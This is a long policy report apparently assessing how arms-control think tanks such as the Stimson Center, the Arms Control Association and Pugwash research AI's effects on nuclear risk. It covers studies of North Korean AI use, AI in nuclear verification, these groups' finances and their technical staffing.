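Stimson's most substantial recent work on AI is about North Korea. It comes from the center's Korea Program and from 38 North, a Stimson program that publishes analysis of the country. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), written for 38 North, Hyuk Kim used scientific journals and state media to examine what the country had managed to do with AI under heavy sanctions. Kim found AI research in government, universities and companies, going back to the 1990s. Much of it dealt with civilian problems such as drought and air pollution. Kim then examined two papers more closely.

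In the civilian paper, two nuclear scientists at Kim Il-sung University used a genetic algorithm to arrange the fuel in a power reactor. The program scores many possible arrangements, then combines and randomly alters the best ones to produce a new batch. After many rounds, it finds a layout that generates more power without overheating any of the rods. The reactor in the paper is a 1,000-megawatt design, far larger than anything North Korea has built. Kim was more interested in the scientists' wider work on burnup, or how fuel changes as a reactor uses it. The same knowledge helps in judging when spent fuel contains plutonium suitable for weapons. Kim recommended watching how the scientists used AI, but did not accuse them of working on weapons.

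The military paper describes a battle simulation that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward depended on winning the battle, the share of shells that hit the enemy, and how much of the length of the battle the software's side survived. Kim inferred that the researchers had artillery battles in mind, not national strategy. Software trained on this reward would not learn to hold its fire when firing might lead to a wider war.

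Kim's evidence of foreign help is weaker. The North Korean paper cited a Chinese researcher with military ties, but anyone can cite a published article. Kim also found that between 2018 and 2020, a researcher with the same name as the lead author had written papers with Chinese scientists, one of whom was associated with a company under US financial restrictions. The journal gave few details about the lead author, so the match rests mainly on the name and the field.

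The more important finding is that North Korea could get around sanctions, which mostly target physical goods, by adapting existing AI models. Retraining a finished model for a new purpose takes much less data and computing power than training the original. Kim gave the example of a foreign model that recognizes objects from the air, which North Korean researchers could retrain on pictures of military equipment. They could receive the model by email and rent computing power from a cloud company, so no chip would have to cross a border. Kim wanted governments to press cloud companies to screen new customers more carefully, and conference organizers to warn scholars about the risks of collaboration. Screening could make it harder to rent computing power, but it would not stop anyone from downloading a publicly released model.

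The press quickly covered the study. Interaksyon's *North Korea's AI development raises concerns, report says* noted that a day after the study appeared, South Korea's intelligence service said North Korean hackers had used generative AI to look for targets. A follow-up, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), examined the country's research ties abroad.

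Two years after Kim's study, Michael Barnhart described North Korea's daily use of AI in 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). North Korea sends technology workers into foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state, and Barnhart reported that these workers used deepfake images and altered voices more often from the third quarter of 2025. One worker, interviewing for a job at an AI organization, copied the call's subtitles into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in the same worker that day, all for AI jobs.

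Some workers steal their employers' technology, so these jobs give North Korea another way to acquire knowledge that sanctions are supposed to keep out. Barnhart recommended checks during remote hiring, such as confirming that the applicant on screen is real and analyzing typing patterns. Outsiders can't check the account of the interview because it comes from Barnhart's own unpublished analysis, but a general survey of AI risk would be unlikely to include such detail.

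Barnhart's paper belongs to a project on AI and disinformation that the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public diplomacy body, pays for. The Stimson Center's *Countering AI Disinformation and Implications for the US-ROK Alliance* describes its aim as understanding how AI can spread false information and how the United States and its allies could respond. It has produced at least three other papers:

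- Shin (2026), in *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content*, asked how AI is changing the production and spread of false information, and concluded that it calls for international rules. Jieun Shin is a professor of media, not a member of Stimson's staff.
- Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, in the Stimson Center's *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance* (2026), asked how China's military tries to influence South Korean opinion and elections, and what AI might add. The paper recommends closer coordination between Washington and Seoul.
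- The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) examines the country's new AI law, which is meant to encourage innovation while managing social risks. It concludes that the government faces difficulties in carrying out the law but could take steps to make it more effective.

The project covers China as well as Korea, and its papers make up most of the Stimson Center's *AI Security* topic page. Barnhart expects North Korea to experiment with AI in commanding its strategic forces, which would directly affect the risk of nuclear war, but mentions this only in passing. The funder's subject was disinformation, so the project had little reason to pursue the question.

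### AI for nuclear inspectors

The work closest to Stimson's origins in arms control is about verification, or checking that countries are not secretly making or testing nuclear weapons. In 2025, for the 80th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Stimson Center published a commentary on how AI, 3D printing and quantum technology would affect verification. According to the commentary, all three can help inspectors but also people who want to deceive them.

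The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, increasingly uses AI to analyze data from its surveillance systems. A camera in a fuel store that took one picture every ten minutes, for example, would produce more than 52,000 a year, nearly all of them showing nothing. If software could safely set aside 99 percent, an inspector would have about 530 left to examine.

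According to the commentary, however, AI also makes it easy to fabricate convincing images. If someone replaced the camera's pictures with fakes of an undisturbed room, the software would set those aside too, and the inspector would never see them. Better software alone can't fix this, because the agency has to know that each picture came from its camera, much as officers in a nuclear command have to know that a warning came from a real satellite.

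In 2017 a reactor in Slovenia received a 3D-printed pump part that engineers had made without the original drawings. Printing parts is useful when the supplier has gone out of business, but it creates a problem for nuclear export controls. These depend heavily on watching shipments, and a person with a suitable printer needs only a design file. The commentary suggests that printers could keep digital records of what they make, so that inspectors could trace a part. This would work well at a factory that wants to prove its honesty, but the operators of a secret plant would keep no records or false ones.

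Quantum sensors, which measure tiny physical changes very precisely, might one day confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without revealing its design. They might also detect submerged submarines or missile launchers behind walls, including the forces that a country relies on to retaliate. As with the satellite images discussed at the Rome workshop, improving these tools for verification may also make them more useful for targeting.

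The commentary mainly recommends a "community of practice" in which companies, governments and international organizations develop a common vocabulary. The UN workshop had asked for much the same thing in 2019. The commentary does not explain who would convene this community, what error rate is acceptable in inspection software, or when an inspector should overrule the software. It does a good job of identifying the dangers of combining these technologies, but an inspection agency would need a longer technical study before changing its procedures.

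The Stimson Center's *Converging Technology and Global Security* describes a program that lists AI alongside blockchain, 3D printing and genetic engineering. The projects it describes, however, test blockchain, a kind of shared record that is hard to alter, for tracking nuclear material and sensitive trade. Cindy Vestergaard, who leads the program, previously ran Stimson's work on nuclear safeguards and on blockchain, according to the Stimson Center's *Cindy Vestergaard*.

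In February 2025 the Stimson Center and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held *Atoms and Algorithms* (2025), a webinar on AI in nuclear energy that Vestergaard helped moderate. Intel's chief data scientist gave the introduction, and regulators from the United States, Canada and Britain explained the principles for AI in nuclear plants that they had published together the previous September. The two centers brought the audience and the nuclear knowledge, and relied on the speakers for technical expertise.

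### Microsoft's fellowship and work in other programs

Stimson's longest-running AI project is a fellowship on responsible AI, unrelated to nuclear weapons. Its Strategic Foresight Hub, which studies long-term trends, has run the fellowship since 2023 with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which funds it. According to the Stimson Center, the fellows receive a stipend and meet online to discuss how AI affects developing countries. Articles in the center's *Responsible AI Fellowship* series cover digital change in Central Asia, government efficiency in Thailand, and the use of AI in courts, which can speed up case management but threatens ethics and public trust.

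Two Microsoft employees help run the fellowship and sit on Stimson's Loomis Council, an advisory body. Microsoft describes the program as one of the ways it seeks feedback from people around the world. The fellows' discussions therefore provide public research for Stimson and advice for Microsoft, which sells AI. This does not make the fellows' conclusions wrong, and their article on courts openly criticizes the technology. But a fellow who thought a country should avoid buying American AI systems would be presenting that view to an audience that included Microsoft.

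Stimson's main concern in South Asia is war between India and Pakistan. Its regional program has interviewed experts on drone warfare, and its magazine, South Asian Voices, has published several articles on military AI. A 2026 article contrasts the fighting of May 2025 with the older expectation that governments in a crisis would detect an attack, confirm who was responsible, discuss what to do and then act. Another, *The Militarization of AI in South Asia*, warns that an autonomous weapon on the disputed border in Kashmir could misread ordinary military activity and start a crisis that turns nuclear.

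The Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI* (2026), a joint event with the Strategic Foresight Hub, had a more commercial focus. Speakers, including some from the Indian embassy, Microsoft Research and Mastercard, discussed how openly available AI models could help the United States and India build up their AI industries.

AI is less visible in the Stimson Center's work on conventional arms. Recent publications on the center's page for that work cover private military companies and reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty. The broader research area, *Trade & Technology*, covers export controls, technical standards and data governance, and features the Microsoft-funded fellows. Elsewhere, Ferial Saeed has written about AI and American democracy for the Strategic Foresight Hub, and in May 2026 the center advertised events on AI in disaster response and on AI policy for the next generation.

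### No one in charge of AI

Stimson does a good deal of work on AI but does not appear to have an AI program. Its April 2026 staff list includes no AI director and no one with the title of computer scientist or AI engineer. The only person with AI in their title is Giulia Neaher, a research analyst on the Microsoft fellowship. Some staff may know more about the technology than their titles suggest. Several directors could claim AI as part of their work, including Vestergaard; Richard Ponzio, who runs the global governance program; and Allison Pytlak, who runs the cyber security program.

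Advisers hold some of the Stimson Center's technical knowledge. David Bray, a technologist who once led a technology policy center at the Atlantic Council, is a distinguished fellow and co-chair of the Loomis Council, according to the profile *David Bray*. An adviser like him can explain a system or introduce an engineer, but other people have to do the research.

Other organizations have assigned AI more clearly to a particular program or team. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up FutureSafe, a program on AI and emerging technology led by Dimitri Kusnezov, according to NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security*. In December 2025, the Center for a New American Security announced three new staff for its AI policy research (CNAS 2025).

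That same month the Stimson Center began a new effort on nuclear weapons and energy across its programs. Its *Nuclear Disruption* (2025), which invites readers to support the effort, names ten experts on subjects from Iran to nuclear security. It lists AI among the technologies changing reactor design, verification and decision-making, but does not put anyone in charge of AI.

The Stimson Center's *AI Policy for Stimson Publications* (2025) applies to every program, but it is a set of rules for authors, not research on AI. It requires authors to disclose how they used generative AI and to check its output. Authors whose work repeatedly raises concerns about undisclosed use can no longer write for Stimson.

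Adding AI to existing subjects has advantages. Kim's study depended on reading North Korean journals and knowing which institutes mattered, and a specialist in machine learning could not easily have done either. Staff in a regional program also already know the officials who might use their findings. Because AI is entering so many fields, a separate AI department could end up writing general technology papers that nobody in those fields needs.

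Stimson's programs can work on the same question without connecting their answers. Kim warned that North Korea could retrain a foreign model for military use. The event on US-India cooperation covered the benefits of making models openly available, which lets anyone with a computer obtain them without permission. Both positions may be right, because the benefits to India could outweigh the help to North Korea, or because developers could withhold only the most dangerous models. But a government deciding whether to restrict open models has to weigh those benefits against the military risk, and nobody at Stimson appears to have the job of doing so. An AI director could commission a paper on that tradeoff, and could also take up North Korean nuclear command, which the disinformation project left aside.

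One senior person with a technical background, rather than a full department, might be enough to review drafts from every program, notice such gaps and keep up with the technology. But that person would need authority over some research money, because program directors will usually give priority to the work their own funders expect.

### Sahar Khan's paper on South Asia

Sahar Khan was deputy director of Stimson's South Asia program from 2023 to 2025. *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan 2026) combines regional and military knowledge, as Stimson's approach is supposed to encourage, but Khan wrote it as an independent analyst. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), which works on security in the region, published it in March 2026.

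Khan mainly argues that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war without being part of any nuclear system. India created a high-level council on military AI in 2019. Pakistan's air force has set up AI research centers, and in February 2026 it completed an exercise that combined crewed aircraft with attack drones. If one side believes that the other's AI can find its air bases, command posts and missile units, it may fear losing them early in a war and feel pressure to strike first. This can happen even if the AI works less well than that side fears.

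She proposed four measures that would not require a treaty. Both governments would publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches. They would set up a hotline for drone incidents. During an unclear alert, their air defenses would wait for a second confirmation before widening their targets. The governments would also informally agree not to hack systems close to nuclear command.

Khan's pause is well designed because it lets a battery defend itself and slows only the next step, when the software might add more targets after mistaking one drone for a swarm. A rule against firing until someone had confirmed the threat would be useless against a missile that arrives in under a minute. The hotline is harder to achieve because an officer explaining an accident might have to admit that the enemy had fooled a radar, and so reveal how to fool it again. The understanding on hacking resembles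 the ban on cyber operations that Meyer discussed in Hiroshima, which no state able to act on it has taken up.

The paper is as useful to officials in New Delhi and Islamabad as it would have been with Stimson's name on it. But if Pakistan's air force asked how a drone hotline would work, the person best prepared to answer would no longer be at Stimson. A program could have kept her notes and contacts and assigned a colleague to continue her work. The Arms Control Association depends on Klare in a similar way.

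However, Khan's biography mentions no AI project at Stimson, so she may have taken up the subject after she left, and Stimson may not have lost any work in progress. Its South Asia program still has a director, several regional specialists, a magazine and its interviews on drones and air defense. With these, someone there could develop Khan's proposals, for example by asking retired Indian and Pakistani officers to play through a drone incident with and without the hotline.

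## The money, staff and technical knowledge behind the work

American nonprofits report their revenue, spending and top salaries every year on Form 990, a public tax return. The form doesn't list AI spending separately, but it gives a good idea of whether an organization could easily afford another specialist.

The table's figures for the Arms Control Association and Stimson come from the pages *Arms Control Association* and *Henry L Stimson Center*, where the news organization ProPublica compiles their tax returns. Most of the figures for US Pugwash, the American affiliate, come from Siviq, a website that does similar work. The last row comes from the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group about the size of the Arms Control Association.

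| Organization | Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | To June 2025 | $1,490,547 | $1,689,329 | -$198,782 | $1,317,256 |
| Arms Control Association | To June 2024 | $1,588,444 | $1,816,177 | -$227,733 | $1,550,281 |
| Stimson Center | 2024 | $14,861,548 | $13,743,006 | +$1,118,542 | $7,673,703 |
| US Pugwash | 2024 | $40,100 | $22,875 | +$17,225 | About $75,000 |
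| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | 2024 | $1,289,993 | $1,490,265 | -$200,272 | $6,194,652 |

The association's next return, for the year to June 2026, will be the first to cover the Firebreaks grant.

### Deficits at the association, growth at Stimson

The Arms Control Association has spent more than it took in for four years in a row, by a total of about $465,000. The first two deficits were under $20,000 each, and the last two were around $200,000 each. Contributions fell 16 percent in the latest year, but other revenue rose from $6,504 to $170,754, which made up for much of the drop.

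A deficit on these forms can reflect when grants were recorded. The association uses accrual accounting, under which a nonprofit often records all of a two-year grant in the year the funder promises it. Stimson's returns may show the effect, with a surplus of $3.4 million in 2018 and then deficits of $3.7 million over the next two years. Timing explains the association's latest deficit less well, because Carnegie Corporation of New York renewed its two-year general support in early June 2025, just before the fiscal year closed.

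The association's net assets would cover about nine months of spending. They would last six or seven years if it kept losing $200,000 a year, but less than four if it also hired an AI specialist for $150,000 a year without new income.

Reported salaries other than Kimball's fell from $1,026,830 to $534,676 in a single year, apparently because the association started to report benefits separately rather than because it lost half its staff. Intellispect, another site that republishes the forms, shows zeros for employee benefits and payroll taxes in the year to June 2023. The association had 11 people on its payroll and must have paid payroll taxes, so it probably included them under salaries. Siviq's copy of the following year's return has the same pattern. The 2025 return lists $51,984 in other compensation for Kimball, where there had been nothing before.

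If everyone's benefits were the same share of pay as Kimball's, total staff costs, including payroll taxes, were roughly $985,000 in the latest year, about 14 percent less than the year before. This estimate is rough, but the salary lines are too unreliable to support a more dramatic conclusion. For example, the return for the year to June 2021 lists Kimball's pay as $5,180, although it was $121,000 in the years before and after.

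Stimson spends about eight times as much as the association, and its spending has more than doubled since 2017. Its best-paid staff in 2024 included five people titled senior fellow and director, who each cost between $180,000 and $205,000 including benefits. An AI director at that level would add about 1.5 percent to Stimson's spending but 11 or 12 percent to the association's, and would earn more than the association's executive director. Much of Stimson's revenue probably comes with conditions, so its president could not simply move money from river dams to AI. But Stimson is big enough to afford one more senior salary, and it lacks an AI director more because of its priorities and fundraising than because of its size.

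### What the AI grant pays for

Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Firebreaks project $500,000, or $250,000 a year, which is about 15 percent of what the Arms Control Association spent in the year to June 2025. The association shares the grant with two partners, and they have not published the split. An equal split would give the association about $83,000 a year, or 5 percent of its spending.

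In the year to June 2024, the association reported 13 employees and $1,151,460 in staff costs, or about $89,000 per person. A full-time position probably costs more, since some employees are likely to have worked only part of the year. An equal one-third share of the grant would not quite pay for one average employee, and would leave nothing to bring experts to a tabletop exercise. The association coordinates the project and may well receive more than a third. Even so, the grant pays for part of a few people's time and the new work adds costs, so it does little to close the deficit.

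General support from Carnegie Corporation of New York matters more to the association. Carnegie's grant page does not give the amounts, but *Arms Control Association*, a profile on the grant-search website Granted, lists two general support payments for 2023, of $313,000 and $391,000. If they are separate payments, they total more than all three partners will receive for the AI project over two years. Carnegie's description of the latest renewal mentions "new risks to nuclear security posed by emerging technologies", so the association can spend some of the money on AI.

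Carnegie has made a broad grant to the association every other year since 2009, so another renewal is likely, but it described the AI grant as one-time funding. The current general support runs out around June 2027 and the AI grant around September. After that, the association could pay for the AI work from its general support, but it would have to divide that money among AI, Iran, nuclear testing and the journal. Membership dues, another flexible source, brought in $198,971 in the year to June 2024, up from $153,243 the year before.

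Depending on one foundation is a risk. Granted also lists operating grants from the MacArthur Foundation to the association of $350,000 to $400,000 each, the last in 2022, but MacArthur is not among the 11 institutional funders the association thanked in June 2026. Carnegie calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, with about $180 million in grants since 1983. If it stopped funding work on AI, there would be no other foundation of that size to take over.

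For now, the money available is growing. In April 2025, a group of funders led by Carnegie committed $10.2 million to nuclear expertise, including on how nuclear weapons interact with space and AI (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). The group announced its first eight grants in January 2026, along with 12 of Carnegie's own (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). But only two of the 20 grant summaries mention AI, and those two grants total $850,000. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, will use AI to simulate how a crisis escalates, and the Institute for Security and Technology will teach nuclear experts about AI. Stimson is not on this list or on the October 2025 list that included Firebreaks. Other funders, including Microsoft and the Korea Foundation, have paid for its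 AI work.

### Pugwash's money

Pugwash's American tax returns make it look closer to closing than it is. According to Siviq, US Pugwash's revenue fell from $476,879 in 2018 to $397,887 in 2019 and $26,100 in 2020. It has stayed near that level since. Granted's *Us Pugwash* lists gifts of $30,000 and $20,000 from two small foundations in 2022, which account for almost all of that year's revenue.

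Carnegie's grant records explain most of the drop. In December 2017 the foundation gave US Pugwash two years of core support for the international Pugwash Conferences. When that support ended, Carnegie made its next grant directly to the international body, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. US Pugwash seems to have mainly passed the money on, so its revenue collapsed when Carnegie began funding the international body directly.

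In December 2025 Carnegie returned to its earlier route, awarding US Pugwash $500,000 over 24 months, as much as the Firebreaks partners received. At $250,000 a year, the grant is about 11 times what US Pugwash spent in 2024. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* is almost entirely about the international organization, its new leadership and its meetings across political divides. It refers to "advanced technologies" but does not mention AI. Because the grant is for general support, Pugwash could spend all of it on the Middle East and still be doing what Carnegie funded.

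General support suits an organization whose subjects change with the news. Pugwash can hold an AI workshop without first persuading a funder that the topic deserves one. It can then hold another if the first goes well, or drop the subject without breaking a commitment.

The international body's total spending is harder to find because Pugwash does not appear to publish accounts. Its support page lists several current and recent funders, including the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Pugwash has relied on large American foundations before. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, MacArthur gave it nine grants worth $2,875,000 between 1991 and 2005.

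### The people who do the work

The Arms Control Association's *Forging a Safer Path in the New Nuclear Era* (2026), the program for its annual meeting in June, puts the organization's staff at ten and its budget at around $1.6 million. Five of the ten edit and produce the journal or handle finance, operations and communications. Of the other five, Kimball runs the organization, Xiaodon Liang coordinates Firebreaks, and Kelsey Davenport covers the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour works for a coalition of physicists that the association hosts, and Libby Flatoff does research and organizes events. The program lists Klare separately as a visiting fellow.

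Liang also covers US nuclear weapons policy and its budget, arms control in general, and relations with Russia and China. The 2026 program adds emerging technologies at the end of this list, but his profile on the Arms Control Association's website, *Xiaodon Liang*, leaves them out. His doctorate in international relations examined how governments in semi-industrialized countries manage their arms industries. That training is useful for understanding why armed forces buy what they buy, but it doesn't cover how neural networks fail.

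The annual meeting, held nearly nine months into the AI grant, had no panel on AI. Its three panels covered the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Middle East and multilateral diplomacy, and Liang moderated the last one. None of the three priorities Kimball named in his welcome concerned AI. There were good reasons for this, since New START had expired and the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference had ended only 11 days before. The association also held a public event on AI in September. Still, the June meeting brought former ambassadors and arms control officials together, and the project could have tried out a few early safeguards on them at almost no cost.

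Pugwash lists four staff on its leadership page: a programme director, a programme coordinator and two Pugwash-Carnegie fellows. One fellow works on European security. The other, Nicolas Ayala Arboleda, became the first Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security in June 2026, a month before the Rome workshop. Pugwash's *Science and Security* page names him as the only staff member on two projects. Karen Hallberg leads one, on how a nuclear war would affect food supplies, economies and societies. Götz Neuneck, the chair of the Pugwash Council, leads the other, on emerging technologies and strategic stability. The programme covers quantum technologies, synthetic biology, advanced materials and nanotechnology as well as AI.

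AI would get an eighth of Ayala Arboleda's time if he divided it equally between the projects, and then equally among four groups of technologies. It probably gets more, since Pugwash has just held a workshop on the subject. But he is also a senior consultant at Novaspace, according to the European Leadership Network's *Nicolas Ayala Arboleda*. He has a master's degree in politics and technology from the Technical University of Munich, and his own work has mostly been on space, neurotechnology and encryption. He is closer to the technical side than most people in arms control, and he gives Pugwash a member of staff who can follow up after a workshop. When Pugwash announced his appointment, Hallberg said she expected to appoint more fellows, so a later one could concentrate on AI.

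None of the three organizations appears to employ anyone with training in machine learning, although a short staff profile might omit it. They rely on outsiders for technical knowledge. Retired officers and scholars provide it for *Arms Control Today*, as does the Berkeley lab for Firebreaks. Stimson has drawn on expertise from Microsoft and Intel, and the Rome workshop included computer scientists and people from industry.

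How much an organization learns from outside experts depends on the arrangement. A university partner can answer questions for as long as the grant lasts, while a panel offers an hour or so. A photo caption in Kimball's September editorial names the five people who discussed AI in nuclear weapon systems with Kimball at Castel Gandolfo on July 14, 2026. One of them, Jason Pruet, worked at OpenAI. Another, Andre Geim, won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on graphene, a form of carbon, rather than on AI. The physicists' coalition at the association is also a limited source of AI knowledge. Its members can read a statistical argument, and some may use machine learning in their research, but they joined to campaign for changes in nuclear policy.

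Company staff can explain how a model behaves under unusual conditions, but a listener with no technical background can't tell which awkward results they left out.

### Two comparable groups

The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, has organized itself differently. In February 2026 it brought more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and foundations to Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), its summary of the meeting, thanks Oliver Stephenson, the Federation's associate director for AI and emerging technology policy, and two researchers from its long-running project on nuclear arsenals. AI policy staff and nuclear specialists therefore worked on the same document.

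The summary warns of "function creep", in which people start to use a low-risk tool for more dangerous work. The safeguards that Kimball and the Pugwash participants have proposed don't include this idea. Suppose the military buys software that learns what a radar's normal readings look like in order to predict when it will need repair. An officer notices that the software also flags strange readings, and after a year the warning center is consulting it during alerts, though nobody has tested it for that job or decided to put AI in early warning. The Federation suggests that a tool should need new review, testing and authorization before it moves to a more sensitive function.

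The report does not attribute ideas to individuals, so it is impossible to tell whether the Federation's own AI staff thought of this. The Federation also had outside specialists, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, write the background papers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for the work. Jon Wolfsthal, the director who had led the wider program, left before the report came out. His departure might have stopped a smaller group, but his colleagues finished the report. They also had a separate nuclear project, for which Carnegie gave the Federation and a British partner $500,000 to study threats to mobile missile launchers and submarines.

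The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation spends slightly less than the Arms Control Association and has enough savings to cover more than four years of spending, so it could hire an AI specialist with much less risk. Yet a summer intern, Jack Higgins, wrote its July 2025 blog post on AI. This suggests that savings alone do not lead a group to hire AI staff.

Higgins's (2025) post, *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, sensibly argued that warning systems must still work if the AI fails, and that leaders should use any time AI saves to think. He also suggested running several AI programs trained on different data, so that bad data in one would not mislead them all. As with the warning checks in the training-tape case, this would help only if the programs failed independently, and they might not if all their training data came from similar simulations. An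 engineer could test for this by measuring how often the programs fail on the same cases, but an intern who leaves in August has no time to arrange that.

### The case for and against technical staff

The shortage of people who understand both subjects extends well beyond these groups. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, most nuclear experts in universities and civil society "lack the technical fluency to assess" how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. Carnegie cites no survey, and it has a reason to describe the problem as serious because it is explaining a grant. But it has funded these experts for four decades and read many of their proposals. Participants at the Federation's roundtable described the same gap between policymakers and AI developers that the Rome workshop later found.

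Carnegie has responded by funding the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training program that the Institute for Security and Technology will run for 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear specialists a year. They will attend intensive courses in Silicon Valley and complete research projects with mentors from both fields. The grant is $400,000 over two years, or about $6,700 to $8,000 per fellow. That is a small fraction of a salary, and the fellows will take what they learn back to their existing jobs. The program could teach nuclear analysts which questions to ask engineers, though it is too short to make them engineers.

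For an arms control group, that may be enough. These organizations exist to bring people together and turn what specialists know into rules that governments can accept. They need someone who can understand an engineer and explain the point to a diplomat, which is a different skill from building models. The scientists who suggested automatic seismic stations at Pugwash in 1962 had jobs elsewhere, so Pugwash did not need to employ seismologists. A staff engineer would also have trouble keeping up with a field that changes every few months, and could earn far more at an AI company. Most importantly, an engineer without a security clearance could not inspect a nuclear command system any more than Liang can.

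People on the other side of the argument can point to how companies and armed forces describe their own products. Suppose a contractor tells a closed meeting that its warning software gave the right answer in 99.9 percent of 10,000 simulated alerts. If only ten of the simulations were real attacks, a program that answered "no attack" every time would have scored the same. Anyone comfortable with statistics would catch that, but it takes more specialized knowledge to ask whether the test cases came from the same simulator as the training data. If they did, a good score might mean little outside the simulator. A group that doesn't know to ask will repeat the 99.9 percent in its report, and officials may trust the number more because an independent organization published it.

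The Federation's roundtable participants thought governments most needed to improve this kind of testing. They described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others that look similar. They wanted tests of the software and its human operators together, covering false alarms, deliberate attempts to fool the system, and changes in performance over time. An outside group could not run those tests on a classified system, but it could judge whether a government's published description of its tests covered the right things.

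Part of the work requires no classified information, so the point about security clearances is also weaker than it sounds. For example, an arms control group could repeat the crisis war games that researchers ran with earlier language models whenever a new one came out. A policy analyst could have an AI model write most of the code, but would still need to know whether the result reflected the model or only the wording of the prompt.

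Relying on outside experts does not fully solve the problem either, because a group needs some knowledge of its own to choose the right expert, and more when two experts disagree. Shanahan and Peters, for example, disagree about whether AI models are good enough to inform nuclear decisions. An editor can publish both, but a group that advises Congress has to decide which has the better evidence.

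The case against hiring engineers is weaker for Firebreaks than for Pugwash's meetings or the journal, which draw on outside experts by design. Firebreaks lists safeguards for software, and someone with technical knowledge has to judge whether an interlock would work. The association sensibly brought in the Berkeley lab for this. After September 2027, however, the grant will no longer pay anyone at Berkeley to answer if a congressional office asks whether one of the recommendations still makes sense for a newer system.

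The Arms Control Association and the Stimson Center could share the cost of one technically trained person. Rachel Stohl, who runs Stimson's research programs, already sits on the association's board. If the person earned a Stimson director's salary, each organization would pay about $95,000 a year. For the association, which is running a deficit, that is still close to 6 percent of its spending.

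Sending Liang to a course like the Accelerator would be cheaper. The association would mainly be giving up his time, and while he was away it would have nobody whose main job is to follow the American nuclear budget.
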